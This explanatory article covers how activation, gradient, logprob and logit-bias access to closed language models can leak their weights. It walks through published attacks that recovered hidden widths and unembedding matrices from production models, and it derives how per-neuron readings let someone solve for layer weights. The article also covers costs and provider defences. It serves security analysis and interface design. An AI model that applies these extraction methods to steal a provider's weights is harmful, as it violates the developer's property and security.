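# Weight leakage from exposing attention-head and neuron activations of closed language models

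## What does a research interface expose when it shows activations?

A large language model takes text, split into short units called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a long stack of similar layers. A model's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text, and a large model has billions of them. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes from the weights for each new text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets others use the model through an interface that takes text and returns text, sometimes with probabilities.

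Interpretability researchers study activations to find out how a model arrives at its outputs. Showing the activations of an open-weight model leaks nothing, because anyone can download the weights. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) present a library and a shared service that let researchers inspect and change the inputs, outputs and gradients of every module in a large open model without hosting it themselves. If the same interface were offered for a closed model, every value it returned would be computed from secret weights. Even ordinary outputs reveal something about those weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used them to recover the last weight matrix of two OpenAI models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Activations are much closer to the weights than ordinary outputs are, though how close depends on the activation.

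### One token through one block

The model keeps one running vector per token between layers. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. We write x_t for the vector at position t and d for its number of entries, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in LLaMA 65B.

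A transformer block consists of an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each token separately. The formulas here follow the design of Meta's Llama and similar open models. Developers of closed models tend not to publish their architectures, so applying these formulas to closed models is an assumption, though a fairly safe one for the overall design.

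Before attention, the model normalises the vector. It divides x_t by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain:

```
u_t = g ⊙ x_t / rms(x_t)        rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)
```

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g holds d secret gains. This version is called RMSNorm. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries and adds a learned offset.

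The attention sublayer contains several heads that run in parallel, each on short vectors of d_h entries, often 64 or 128. Every head has its own four matrices, and the formulas leave out the head's index to stay readable. Three of the matrices turn the normalised vector into a query, a key and a value:

```
q_t = W_Q u_t        k_t = W_K u_t        v_t = W_V u_t
```

The model then takes the dot product of the query at position t with the key at every position j up to t. These products are the scores. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into positive fractions that sum to one, the attention pattern:

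```
s_tj = q_t · k_j / √d_h        A_tj = exp(s_tj) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(s_ti)
```

The pattern sets how much of each earlier token's value goes into the head's result r_t, and the fourth matrix, W_O, carries that short result back to the full width d. The sublayer sums the outputs of all heads and adds the sum to the stream:

```
r_t = Σ_{j≤t} A_tj v_j        o_t = W_O r_t        x′_t = x_t + Σ_heads o_t
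```

Textbooks usually describe this last step as stacking the heads' results and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to summing a separate output from each head, and the sum makes "the output of a head" meaningful.

Next the model normalises again, with a second set of gains g′, and passes the vector to a gated MLP. Two matrices project the same input. One projection goes through a fixed nonlinear function φ, and the model multiplies the two together entry by entry:

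```
u′_t = g′ ⊙ x′_t / rms(x′_t)
p_t = W_gate u′_t        c_t = W_up u′_t        a_t = φ(p_t) ⊙ c_t
x″_t = x′_t + W_down a_t
```

Each entry of a_t is the activation of one neuron. The corresponding entry of p_t is that neuron's gate pre-activation, its value before φ is applied. The block outputs x″_t, which becomes the next block's x_t. A final normalisation follows the last block (GPT-3 has 96), and the unembedding matrix W_U then maps the result to the logits z_t, one score per vocabulary token. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities, whose logarithms are the logprobs.

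Real models vary from this pattern. The Pythia models feed the same x_t to attention and the MLP in parallel, so they have no intermediate x′_t (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Many models rotate queries and keys by a fixed angle that depends on the position, or let several query heads share one key and value head. Some add a constant bias after each projection. Mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs per layer and route each token to a few of them. In all these variants, the computation is still a chain of matrix multiplications with a few simple, publicly known functions in between.

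### Hook points and three levels of access

Interpretability software accesses these values through hook points. In TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library, a hook point is a module at a named place in the computation that passes its input on unchanged. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a researcher can attach a function there to copy the value or replace it. If the function returns a new value, the model continues with that value; otherwise, the run continues unchanged.

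The table sorts the block's values by the depth of access a reader needs to see them. Each level normally includes the levels above it. The third column lists the weights needed to compute the value from the stream, omitting the gains unless they are the only weights needed.

| Value | Symbol | Secret weights in between | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, logprobs, logits | z_t | W_U at the last step, the whole model before it | output-only |
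| Stream before, between and after the sublayers | x_t, x′_t, x″_t | a whole sublayer at a time | residual-only |
| Normalised inputs | u_t, u′_t | g, g′ | component-level |
| Queries, keys, values | q_t, k_t, v_t | W_Q, W_K, W_V, one matrix each | component-level |
| Scores and pattern | s_tj, A_tj | W_Q and W_K, as a product | component-level |
| Head results and head outputs | r_t, o_t | the pattern, then W_V, then W_O | component-level |
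| Gate pre-activations, linear branch | p_t, c_t | W_gate, W_up, one matrix each | component-level |
| Neuron activations | a_t | W_gate and W_up through φ | component-level |

The line between the second and third levels is less obvious in practice than in the table. Anyone who can read the stream can already compute the total output of the attention sublayer as x′_t − x_t, even though it looks like an internal value. The total output of the MLP can be found the same way. The normalised input u_t does leak some weights, despite looking harmless. Dividing it by x_t / rms(x_t), entry by entry, gives all d gains from a single token, provided no entry of x_t is zero. These few thousand gains are a tiny part of a model.

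Existing tools do not match these levels neatly either. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) offers one interface for more than 50 model variants. It can read and set the inputs and outputs of layers, attention sublayers and MLPs, as well as attention probabilities on architectures that allow it. It lists access to queries, keys, values and the interior of the MLP as future work. Without the attention probabilities and sublayer inputs, it would offer close to residual-only access, with permission to write. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the same hook name, `attn.hook_out`, for both the output of attention and the residual stream after attention. Because names can be ambiguous in this way, a developer writing an access policy would do better to specify activations by formula.

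The dimensions of the returned arrays also reveal details of the architecture. One reading of the stream reveals its width, d, one reading of all the attention patterns in a layer reveals the number of heads, and one reading of the neurons reveals the MLP's width. An interface could hide these dimensions by padding or relabeling its arrays.

Permission to write activations is separate from permission to read them. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a researcher sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", and the model's next word becomes "lie". Steering (adding a chosen vector during a run) and patching (copying a value from one run into another) both require write permission. Write permission also helps someone who wants the weights, because they can choose inputs directly instead of relying on those that text produces.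 Suppose d is 2 and they set the stream to (1, 0). The second coordinate then contributes nothing, so each pre-activation in the MLP is a known multiple of a single effective weight.

Both NNsight and TransformerLens expose gradients alongside activations, and gradients need particular caution because they can reveal weights directly. A gradient measures how much one value changes when another changes slightly. For a linear step, the gradient equals the weights. For example, the gradient of one gate pre-activation with respect to u′_t is exactly the matching row of W_gate, so an interface that returned this gradient would expose that row.

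### Equations with the weights as unknowns

Anyone who knows the architecture knows how each value in the third level is computed from an input and a secret matrix. Queries, keys, values and the outputs of the two MLP projections are each just an input multiplied by a matrix. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026) note in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* that the attention heads' results depend on the sublayer's input only through the query, key and value projections. A reader who has both the input and the resulting activation can solve for the weights.

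Suppose a neuron has two inputs, u₁ and u₂, and secret weights w₁ and w₂, so its pre-activation is p = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. On one token the inputs are (1, 2) and p is 8. On another the inputs are (3, 1) and p is 9. The only weights that satisfy both equations are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

Computers round activations, often to 16 bits or fewer, so additional readings will not agree perfectly. Suppose a third token has inputs (1, 1). The exact pre-activation would be 5, but the interface returns 5.1. No pair of weights now fits all three equations. The standard remedy is least squares, which finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared misfits. Here it returns w₁ = 2.00 and w₂ = 3.02. The error in the weights is a sixth of the 0.1 error in the reading. With many readings, rounding errors tend to cancel and the estimate becomes more accurate.

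The general case looks the same. Put N input vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U and the N matching activation vectors as the columns of P, so that P = WU. The least-squares estimate of the secret matrix is

```
W ≈ P Uᵀ (U Uᵀ)⁻¹
```

where Uᵀ is U with rows and columns exchanged. Any numerical library computes this in one call. The formula has a condition built in, since the inverse exists only if the inputs point in enough different directions.

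The rank of the inputs determines whether there are enough readings to recover the weights. A matrix's rank is the number of columns left after dropping, one at a time, each column that is a linear combination of the others. Suppose the second token in the example had inputs (2, 4) and pre-activation 16. Its equation would be the first token's equation doubled, so it would add no information. The weights (2, 3) would fit both equations, but so would (0, 4) and (8, 0). The inputs would have rank 1 with 2 unknowns, so no amount of computation could identify the weights from these readings. To determine a row of d weights, a reader needs inputs of rank d, which requires d tokens with linearly independent inputs.

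The narrowest matrix in a product also limits the product's rank. For example, if a head has d = 2 and d_h = 1, W_V could be the row (3, 1) and W_O the column (1, 2). When the head copies information from one token, the product W_O W_V determines what it adds to the stream. The rows of this product are (3, 1) and (6, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1, which equals d_h. In a real model, W_O W_V is a d × d matrix with rank at most d_h. The logits are limited in a similar way. The logit vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens, but it is computed from only d numbers. The logit vectors from any number of prompts therefore span at most d directions, and counting those directions reveals d.

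### Different weights, same function

Different weights can define exactly the same model, so no number of observations can remove all uncertainty about the weights. Changes to the weights that leave the model the same are called symmetries, and transformers have many.

Neurons have no natural order. If two neurons have activations 5 and 7 and W_down multiplies them by 1 and 10, they contribute 75 to one entry of the residual stream. Swapping the neurons, along with their weights in W_gate, W_up and W_down, still gives 75. In the gated design, doubling a neuron's row in W_up and halving its column in W_down also leaves the sum unchanged.

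Gains can be folded into the matrix that follows them. Suppose the gains are 2 and ½ and a neuron's stored weights are 1 and 6. The neuron multiplies its first input by 2 × 1 and its second by ½ × 6, exactly as if the gains were 1 and the weights were 2 and 3. Researchers routinely make this change, and TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module folds the gains into the neighbouring matrices by default before analysis.

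The residual stream has no preferred axes. If every stream vector is rotated by 90 degrees, so that (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1), and the neuron's weights are rotated the same way, from (2, 3) to (−3, 2), their dot product is still 8. *SliceGPT* (2024) shows this for whole transformers. Applying an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) before RMSNorm gives the same result as applying it afterward, because it preserves a vector's length, and the next matrix can undo it. Stretching one axis would fail because it changes the length RMSNorm divides by. RMSNorm's gains act on individual coordinates, so they must be folded into the next matrix before the transformation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains how LayerNorm models can be rewritten as RMSNorm models, so the same argument applies to them.

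Attention heads have similar internal freedom. In the small example above, changing W_V to (6, 2) and W_O to the column (½, 1) would leave their product, and so the head's effect on the stream, unchanged. In real heads, any invertible d_h × d_h matrix can take the place of the factor 2. Queries and keys have the same kind of freedom, which Karbevski and Mijoski count as d_h² numbers per head. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads of width 64, that is 49,152 arbitrary numbers per block. Models that rotate queries and keys by position have less freedom in the queries and keys, because the change has to commute with those rotations.

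A theorem in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) covers many of these changes for a complete language model. Reordering the neurons, the heads or the coordinates of the residual stream preserves the model's function, as does changing basis inside each head. The paper notes that its list is incomplete and omits, for example, the rescaling of normalisation layers.

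The symmetries limit what someone who sees only outputs can learn about the weights. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can determine the exact W_U of a transformer with residual connections from logits alone. Fewer symmetries remain with deeper access, because a symmetry hides only differences that the observer can't see. Rotating the stream leaves the logits unchanged but changes every reading of x_t, so someone who reads the stream knows which basis the model uses. Doubling W_V and halving W_O leaves the head's output unchanged but doubles every value vector.

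### Exact and functional recovery

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes three goals for recovering a model. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original on a chosen kind of input. A copy with high task accuracy is correct about as often as the original but may make different mistakes. Exact extraction is stricter than all three. *SNIFF* (2020), a study of reverse engineering networks through induced hardware faults, defines it as obtaining the same architecture and weight values. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an old one, aims for high fidelity or high task accuracy and does not solve for the weights.

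For someone who wants to use a stolen model, exact recovery has no advantage over functional recovery, because a copy with its neurons reordered and its gains folded into other weights answers every prompt as the original does. Directly comparing stored numbers is therefore a bad test of theft. To check their extracted matrix, Carlini and colleagues first use least squares to find the d × d transformation that brings it closest to the true matrix, then measure the remaining error.

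If someone recovers two neighbouring matrices separately up to symmetry, each is in its own unknown basis, and the two will not work together until the bases match. A full set of matrices recovered this way may therefore not form a working model. Readings of the residual stream remove much of this difficulty because they express the inputs and outputs of every sublayer in one common basis.

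## What has been recovered from production models through their ordinary outputs?

Researchers have recovered the width d of several production models from their ordinary outputs. For two of these models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also extracted the last weight matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, up to a change of basis, for less than $20. Earlier attacks on neural networks started at the input layer and worked up, but this one starts at the output because the last step before the softmax is a matrix multiplication, which is linear.

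### Counting directions to find the width

Suppose an interface returned the logits of every token in the vocabulary. (No commercial interface does, and the group dealt with that separately.) An attacker sends N different prompts and puts the N logit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. Each column is W_U times the final hidden vector for that prompt, so

```
Z = W_U E
```

where the columns of E are the N hidden vectors, which the attacker never sees. W_U has only d columns, so the rank of Z is at most d. It equals d if W_U has full rank and the prompts produce hidden vectors in d independent directions. In trained models both conditions nearly always hold.

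A toy model with width 1 and a three-token vocabulary shows the effect. Let W_U be the column (1, 2, −1), and let two prompts produce the hidden values 3 and 5. The logits are then (3, 6, −3) and (5, 10, −5). Both lie on the same line through the origin in three-dimensional space, as do the logits of every other prompt. If the width were 2, the logits would lie in a plane.

Rounding moves every logit vector slightly out of the subspace, so an exact count of independent directions no longer gives the width. The attack therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in a set of vectors and measures how far the set extends along each one. These measurements are called singular values. If they were 50, 20, 0.002 and 0.001, two directions would carry signal and the others only rounding error, so the width would be 2. Carlini and colleagues sort the singular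 values and place the cut-off where the ratio between neighbours is largest. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, no cut-off appears with fewer than 2,048 prompts, because every direction found carries signal. Beyond 2,048, more prompts add no more large singular values.

To find only the width, the attacker needs logits for any set of somewhat more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary. This takes far fewer queries than recovering the matrix.

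The group tested the method on six open models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA 65B, and estimated the hidden width to within one dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757, while the true width is 768. The researchers then examined the model's final hidden vectors over 10,000 prompts and found that they spanned only 757 dimensions at default precision. All 768 appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, though about a dozen were very faint. The attack had measured the number of dimensions the model uses in practice, which is arguably more informative than its full width.

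An attacker can also use the same singular values to tell which normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm subtracts the average, which removes one direction, then adds an offset, which usually brings one back. If the attacker subtracts the average logit vector from all the others, the offset cancels and the number of large singular values falls by one, whereas with RMSNorm it does not fall. The drop appeared in the data from ada and babbage, as expected for models descended from GPT-2.

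### Recovering the matrix up to a change of basis

The decomposition that reveals the width also produces the matrix. It factors Z as

```
Z = L Σ Rᵀ
```

where L and R have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal. Keep only the d directions that carry signal, and LΣ has the same shape as W_U. Its columns also span the same subspace, so LΣ = W_U G for some invertible d × d matrix G that the attacker doesn't know.

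In the toy model, the logits (3, 6, −3) and (5, 10, −5) are consistent with a W_U of (1, 2, −1) and hidden values of 3 and 5, but equally with a W_U of (2, 4, −2) and hidden values of 1.5 and 2.5. The ambiguity is a single factor at width 1 and the d² numbers in G at width d. In LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, W_U holds 131 million numbers and G only about 17 million.

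Anyone who knew the hidden vectors E could solve for W_U uniquely by least squares. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues in this easier setting, on models with a public encoder and a private final layer. A researcher allowed to read a closed model's last hidden vector could solve for W_U the same way.

After alignment with the true matrices, the group's reconstructions had a root-mean-square error between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2 × 10⁻² for randomly initialised weights. The error was at least 250 times smaller than that of random weights for the Pythia and LLaMA models, and 30 to 50 times smaller for the two GPT-2 models.

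### Rebuilding the logits from five logprobs

OpenAI's interface at the time returned the logprobs of only the five most likely tokens. Customers could also add a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use logit bias to ban words or to steer output into a fixed format, but an attacker can use it to push any token into the top five and read its logprob.

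The reading needs a correction, because the bias also changes the total by which the softmax divides. Carlini and colleagues cancel that total with a reference token R, normally the likeliest one, which stays in the top five without any bias. Suppose the attacker adds B to the logit of token i, and the interface returns the logprobs y_i and y_R. The softmax has subtracted the same amount from both, so it drops out of their difference:

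```
z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B
```

If B is 10 and token i's returned logprob is 7 higher than R's, then i's original logit was 3 lower than R's. The attack can recover only these differences, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but they are enough for the attack.

Each query compares four tokens with the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries for one prompt, and the full attack needs more than d prompts. The researchers reduced the number of queries by making each one cover several prompts. They gave one token a bias so large that the model kept emitting it, and gave four others a slightly smaller bias so that they appeared in the top five at every step. Each emitted token lengthens the text, which creates a new prompt for the next step.

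The group also analyzed a more restrictive interface that returns only the top logprob and allows no bias except −1. Lowering one token's logit would still raise the top token's probability slightly, by an amount that depends on how likely the lowered token was. This attack takes one query per logit but yields only about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits for the reference method.

An interface that returns no logprobs still leaks logits if it lets users set a logit bias. At temperature 0 the model always emits the token with the highest logit, so an attacker can raise the bias on another token until the model emits that one instead. The bias at which the output changes equals the gap between the two logits. Finding this bias one token at a time takes about 10 queries per logit. The best version varies the bias on many tokens at once and recovers 18 bits of precision at 3.7 queries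 per logit, which the researchers estimate is within a factor of two of the fewest possible.

### Five OpenAI models

OpenAI gave advance permission for tests on five models that were available on January 1, 2024. The researchers used the reference method, which was the cheapest and most precise.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of W_U | Error in W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
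| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not extracted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not extracted |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the group not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The matrix costs in the last three rows are extrapolations. One sentence in the paper describes both attacks as working on all five models, but according to the notes to its results, the researchers did not run the matrix attack on these three, to keep the weights secure. They therefore demonstrated the theft of weights only on two small, old models. The method does not depend on model size, though, and the cost rises from a few dollars to a few thousand because of wider models and higher prices per query.

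Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently reported the same weakness at about the same time. They had no agreement with OpenAI to keep quiet about gpt-3.5-turbo, and in February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full output distributions from it. The interface gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers told the copies apart by the gap between the logprobs of the two likeliest tokens, which doesn't change when a bias is applied to other tokens.

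The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The paper's headline estimated width of 4,096 is a guess based on that drop. Corrupted outputs can only add directions, so the true width should be lower, and designers often choose powers of two. If 504 of the outputs had been faulty, a model of width 4,096 would have looked like one of width 4,600. The guess is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't always use powers of two. Its babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and GPT-2 XL has 1,600. The estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo has around 7 billion active parameters depends on this guess, and the paper adds that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more in total.

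The two groups agree more closely on cost. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the whole output subspace, which gives W_U up to the unknown G, would cost $2,724 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and four copies to tell apart. Carlini and colleagues had estimated $2,000.

### A leak that auditors could use

Finlayson and colleagues call the subspace of a model's possible outputs its image, and they regard access to it as a feature worth keeping. Two different models almost never share an image. The researchers took one output from a training checkpoint of the small open model pythia-70m and compared it with the images of that checkpoint, other checkpoints and similar models. The output fit only the image of the checkpoint that produced it, and they did not need to know the prompt to make the comparison.

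Customers could use a model's image to detect unannounced changes to the model. If the outputs change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. A completely new image points to full fine-tuning. A low-rank change would suggest LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to its weights, though the paper gives no efficient algorithm for detecting that case. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, unless the company had fine-tuned it slightly first.

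The authors argue that knowing the width does not let a competitor fully reconstruct the output layer or improve its own model. Full output distributions do help with distillation, but that threat already existed. They conclude that providers do not need to change their interfaces. Carlini and colleagues also describe the immediate practical consequences of this layer leaking as mild, but they want providers to design interfaces with security in mind.

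The accountability argument is reasonable for a single layer, but it depends on the harm being small. Competitors can use the same interface as auditors, so the argument would weaken quickly if that access revealed more of the model. A provider could instead give an auditor the image directly under a confidentiality agreement, but the auditor would have to trust the provider to hand over the right one.

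### The ellipse

The d × d ambiguity can be reduced because the final normalisation gives all the hidden vectors practically the same length, so they lie on a sphere before the learned gains are applied. The linear attack does not use this constraint. In a model of width 2, for example, the normalised vectors lie on a circle. If the gains and W_U together stretch one axis by a factor of 3 and leave the other unchanged, the logits lie on an ellipse three times as long as it is wide. The linear attack finds only the plane containing the ellipse. Fitting the ellipse also reveals the stretch. The only remaining ambiguity is a rotation or reflection of the circle before the stretch, which does not change the ellipse.

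In general, this narrows G from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one and cuts the number of unknowns from d² to about d²/2. Carlini and colleagues describe the method in an appendix and ran it on Pythia-14M, a tiny open model, but judged it impractical at the widths of production models. They also show that, under some formal assumptions, logits cannot narrow G any further.

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated the cost of recovering a model's ellipse from its outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. A model of width 4,096 therefore requires 8.4 million outputs, compared with about 4,096 for the linear attack. Each output takes on the order of d queries, since the interface shows only a few logprobs at a time. The attacker also needs longer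 prompts after using up the one-token prompts, which adds a factor of log d and brings the total cost to the order of d³ log d. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the data would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a hypothetical model of width 8,192 at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, it would have cost $16 million.

Computation is the harder obstacle. Solving about d² equations in d² unknowns takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the width d multiplies the work by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a one-million-parameter model of width 64. The fit was close but slightly underestimated the stretch, because normalisation layers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They also timed a fitting algorithm on ellipses of up to 256 dimensions, using 64 processors, and extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would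 take thousands of years. They advise treating the extrapolation with caution, but a model of width 8,192 is 128 times wider than their test model, so solving the equations would take 128⁶, or about 4 trillion, times as much work.

Those numbers describe the best algorithms the researchers knew of. They have not proved that a faster one is impossible, and they note that a polynomial amount of work is far less than cryptographers require. For now, they propose using the difficulty of extracting the ellipse to identify a model's outputs. Anyone who extracts a model's linear subspace can imitate it, but producing new logprobs that lie on the ellipse seems to require fitting the ellipse first. A trusted third party that held a provider's ellipse could therefore settle a dispute over whether the provider's model had generated a harmful output.

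Even a perfect ellipse would leave the rotation unknown. Carlini and colleagues mention one possible way to find it. Developers usually store the weights of large models in 4 or 8 bits, so each entry can take only a few values, and probably only one choice of G would turn the stolen matrix into such values. Finding that G is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, and they left it to future work.

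### What OpenAI and Google changed

According to a post that accompanied the paper, Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on production interfaces, and notified the affected companies that December. After the customary 90 days, Google restricted queries that combine logprobs with a logit bias. OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024, so that the bias no longer affected the top logprobs its interface returned. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack did not apply to its models.

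The change made the attack more expensive, but an attacker could still use the bias alone and watch for flips in the output. Carlini and colleagues put the difference at a factor of ten. If that ratio held for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the $2,000 estimate would become about $20,000, which is not much for a company that wants the matrix. Finlayson and colleagues added in 2024 that the extra cost shrinks once somebody has mapped the image, because any d logits of a new output then determine all the rest. This saves a factor of about 24 for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width d of 4,096, and whoever maps the image can publish it for others to use.

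The other defences in the paper all have drawbacks, and some do little. Replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens would stop the attack and keep one common use of the bias. A provider could split the last layer in two with a nonlinear function in between, but the extra layer would be very large. It could also disguise the width by adding columns to W_U and feeding them random noise, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. Adding noise to the logits makes extraction less accurate but also makes the outputs less useful. Storing the weights at lower precision does not help, because the attack found the width of LLaMA 7B just as easily at 4 bits as at 16. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt would work in theory, since the attack needs at least d logits from each prompt, but the provider would have to enforce the limit across all accounts and choose a threshold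 that didn't reveal d.

### Which providers still return logprobs

Since 2024, providers have further restricted access to logprobs, mostly without public explanation. In 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a few models. This overlooked Google's Vertex AI platform, for which *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) had announced Gemini logprobs that July.

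Google's support for logprobs in Gemini has been inconsistent. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users reported that logprobs had disappeared from the Gemini 2.5 series around October 24 without an announcement. Previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned logprobs for a while, then began rejecting requests for them, according to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In 2026, a developer named J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs. The reply on the forum said that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

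Whether OpenAI's models return logprobs depends on whether they reason before replying. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in that guide, don't have that setting, so they return no logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token with reasoning off, but that requests for two or more alternatives often produced server errors. One of them later obtained 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are older models without reasoning.

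Logprobs without a working logit bias are much less dangerous than the two together. Each new prompt adds a hidden vector of d unknown numbers, while the top 20 logprobs supply at most 20 equations. When d is several thousand, this attack never has enough equations, however many prompts it uses. A logit bias without logprobs still allows the search for flips. A user's tests in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* showed that gpt-5-chat-latest, a model OpenAI has since scheduled for retirement, accepted a logit bias and a temperature setting but refused to return logprobs.

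Hidden reasoning probably adds separate protection. The attack requires thousands of queries about a single hidden vector. If the model writes a different chain of reasoning before each visible answer, the hidden vector at the first visible token changes from one query to the next.

### Why the attack stops after one layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last matrix. In their post, they answer "Probably not" to whether it could steal a whole model, or at least not by a direct extension, because a single nonlinear function is enough to break the attack. The 2025 work on ellipses adds detail about the same final layer but recovers nothing from the rest of the model.

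The same method cannot be repeated to recover the layers before W_U. An attacker who knows W_U up to G can compute the final hidden vectors, but only in an unknown basis. The model's width was visible because W_U maps each hidden vector to a much wider one, so the outputs fill only a small part of the space available to them. The final hidden vectors, however, fill all d dimensions. Each is a normalised sum of the contributions of every attention and MLP sublayer, and the attacker cannot tell from the sum which sublayer contributed what. Each MLP's contribution has also passed through a nonlinear function, which linear algebra on the outputs cannot undo.

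Older methods recover several layers in full from small networks built from ReLUs, nonlinear functions that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker changes the input by tiny amounts and looks for the points where a neuron switches on. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why these methods fail on production language models. The input is a sequence of tokens, which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount. The models also use other nonlinear functions along with attention and normalisation, they are orders of magnitude larger, and their interfaces return numbers of limited precision.

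Most of these obstacles exist because the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With component-level access, the attacker would also see the values on both sides of each nonlinear function and each head's contribution before the model sums them across heads. The attacker could then attack each matrix separately, much as Carlini and colleagues did with the last one.

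## How do per-head and per-neuron readings reveal the weights?

If an interface shows both a layer's input and a neuron's pre-activation, each token gives one linear equation in the neuron's d weights. A set of d tokens with linearly independent inputs is enough to determine all the weights.

Refael, Hakim and colleagues made this argument for a single layer in *SLIP* (2024). They wanted to split a secret model between a trusted server and a cheap, untrusted computer, and noted that whoever controlled the untrusted computer could collect a layer's inputs and outputs over enough queries and solve for its weights. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) repeats the argument in a formal treatment of the same protocol, and both papers use it to motivate a defence. The equations below for individual heads and neurons are derived from the block's formulas and are not published results, except where a named paper supplies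 the step.

### Three neurons and two tokens

Suppose an MLP layer has two inputs and three neurons, and the neurons' secret weights are (2, 3), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0). On one token the input is (1, 0) and the pre-activations are 2, −1 and 0.5. These are each neuron's first weight, because the second input entry is zero. On another token the input is (1, 1) and the pre-activations are 5, 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the first token's readings gives the second weights, 3, 1 and 0, so two tokens are enough to recover all six weights.

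The number of tokens needed depends on the number of inputs to the layer, not the number of neurons, because each token adds an equation for every neuron. A layer with two inputs and 3,000 neurons would also need only two tokens.

Some models add a bias to each pre-activation, which is one more unknown per neuron, so the reader needs d + 1 tokens. The reader can append a 1 to every input vector and treat the bias as the weight on that 1.

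The reader can use the stream x′_t in place of the normalised input u′_t. Dividing x′_t by its typical size gives the normalised vector without its gains, and solving with that vector gives W_gate with the gains folded in. Hiding the normalised inputs therefore does not protect these weights if the stream is shown.

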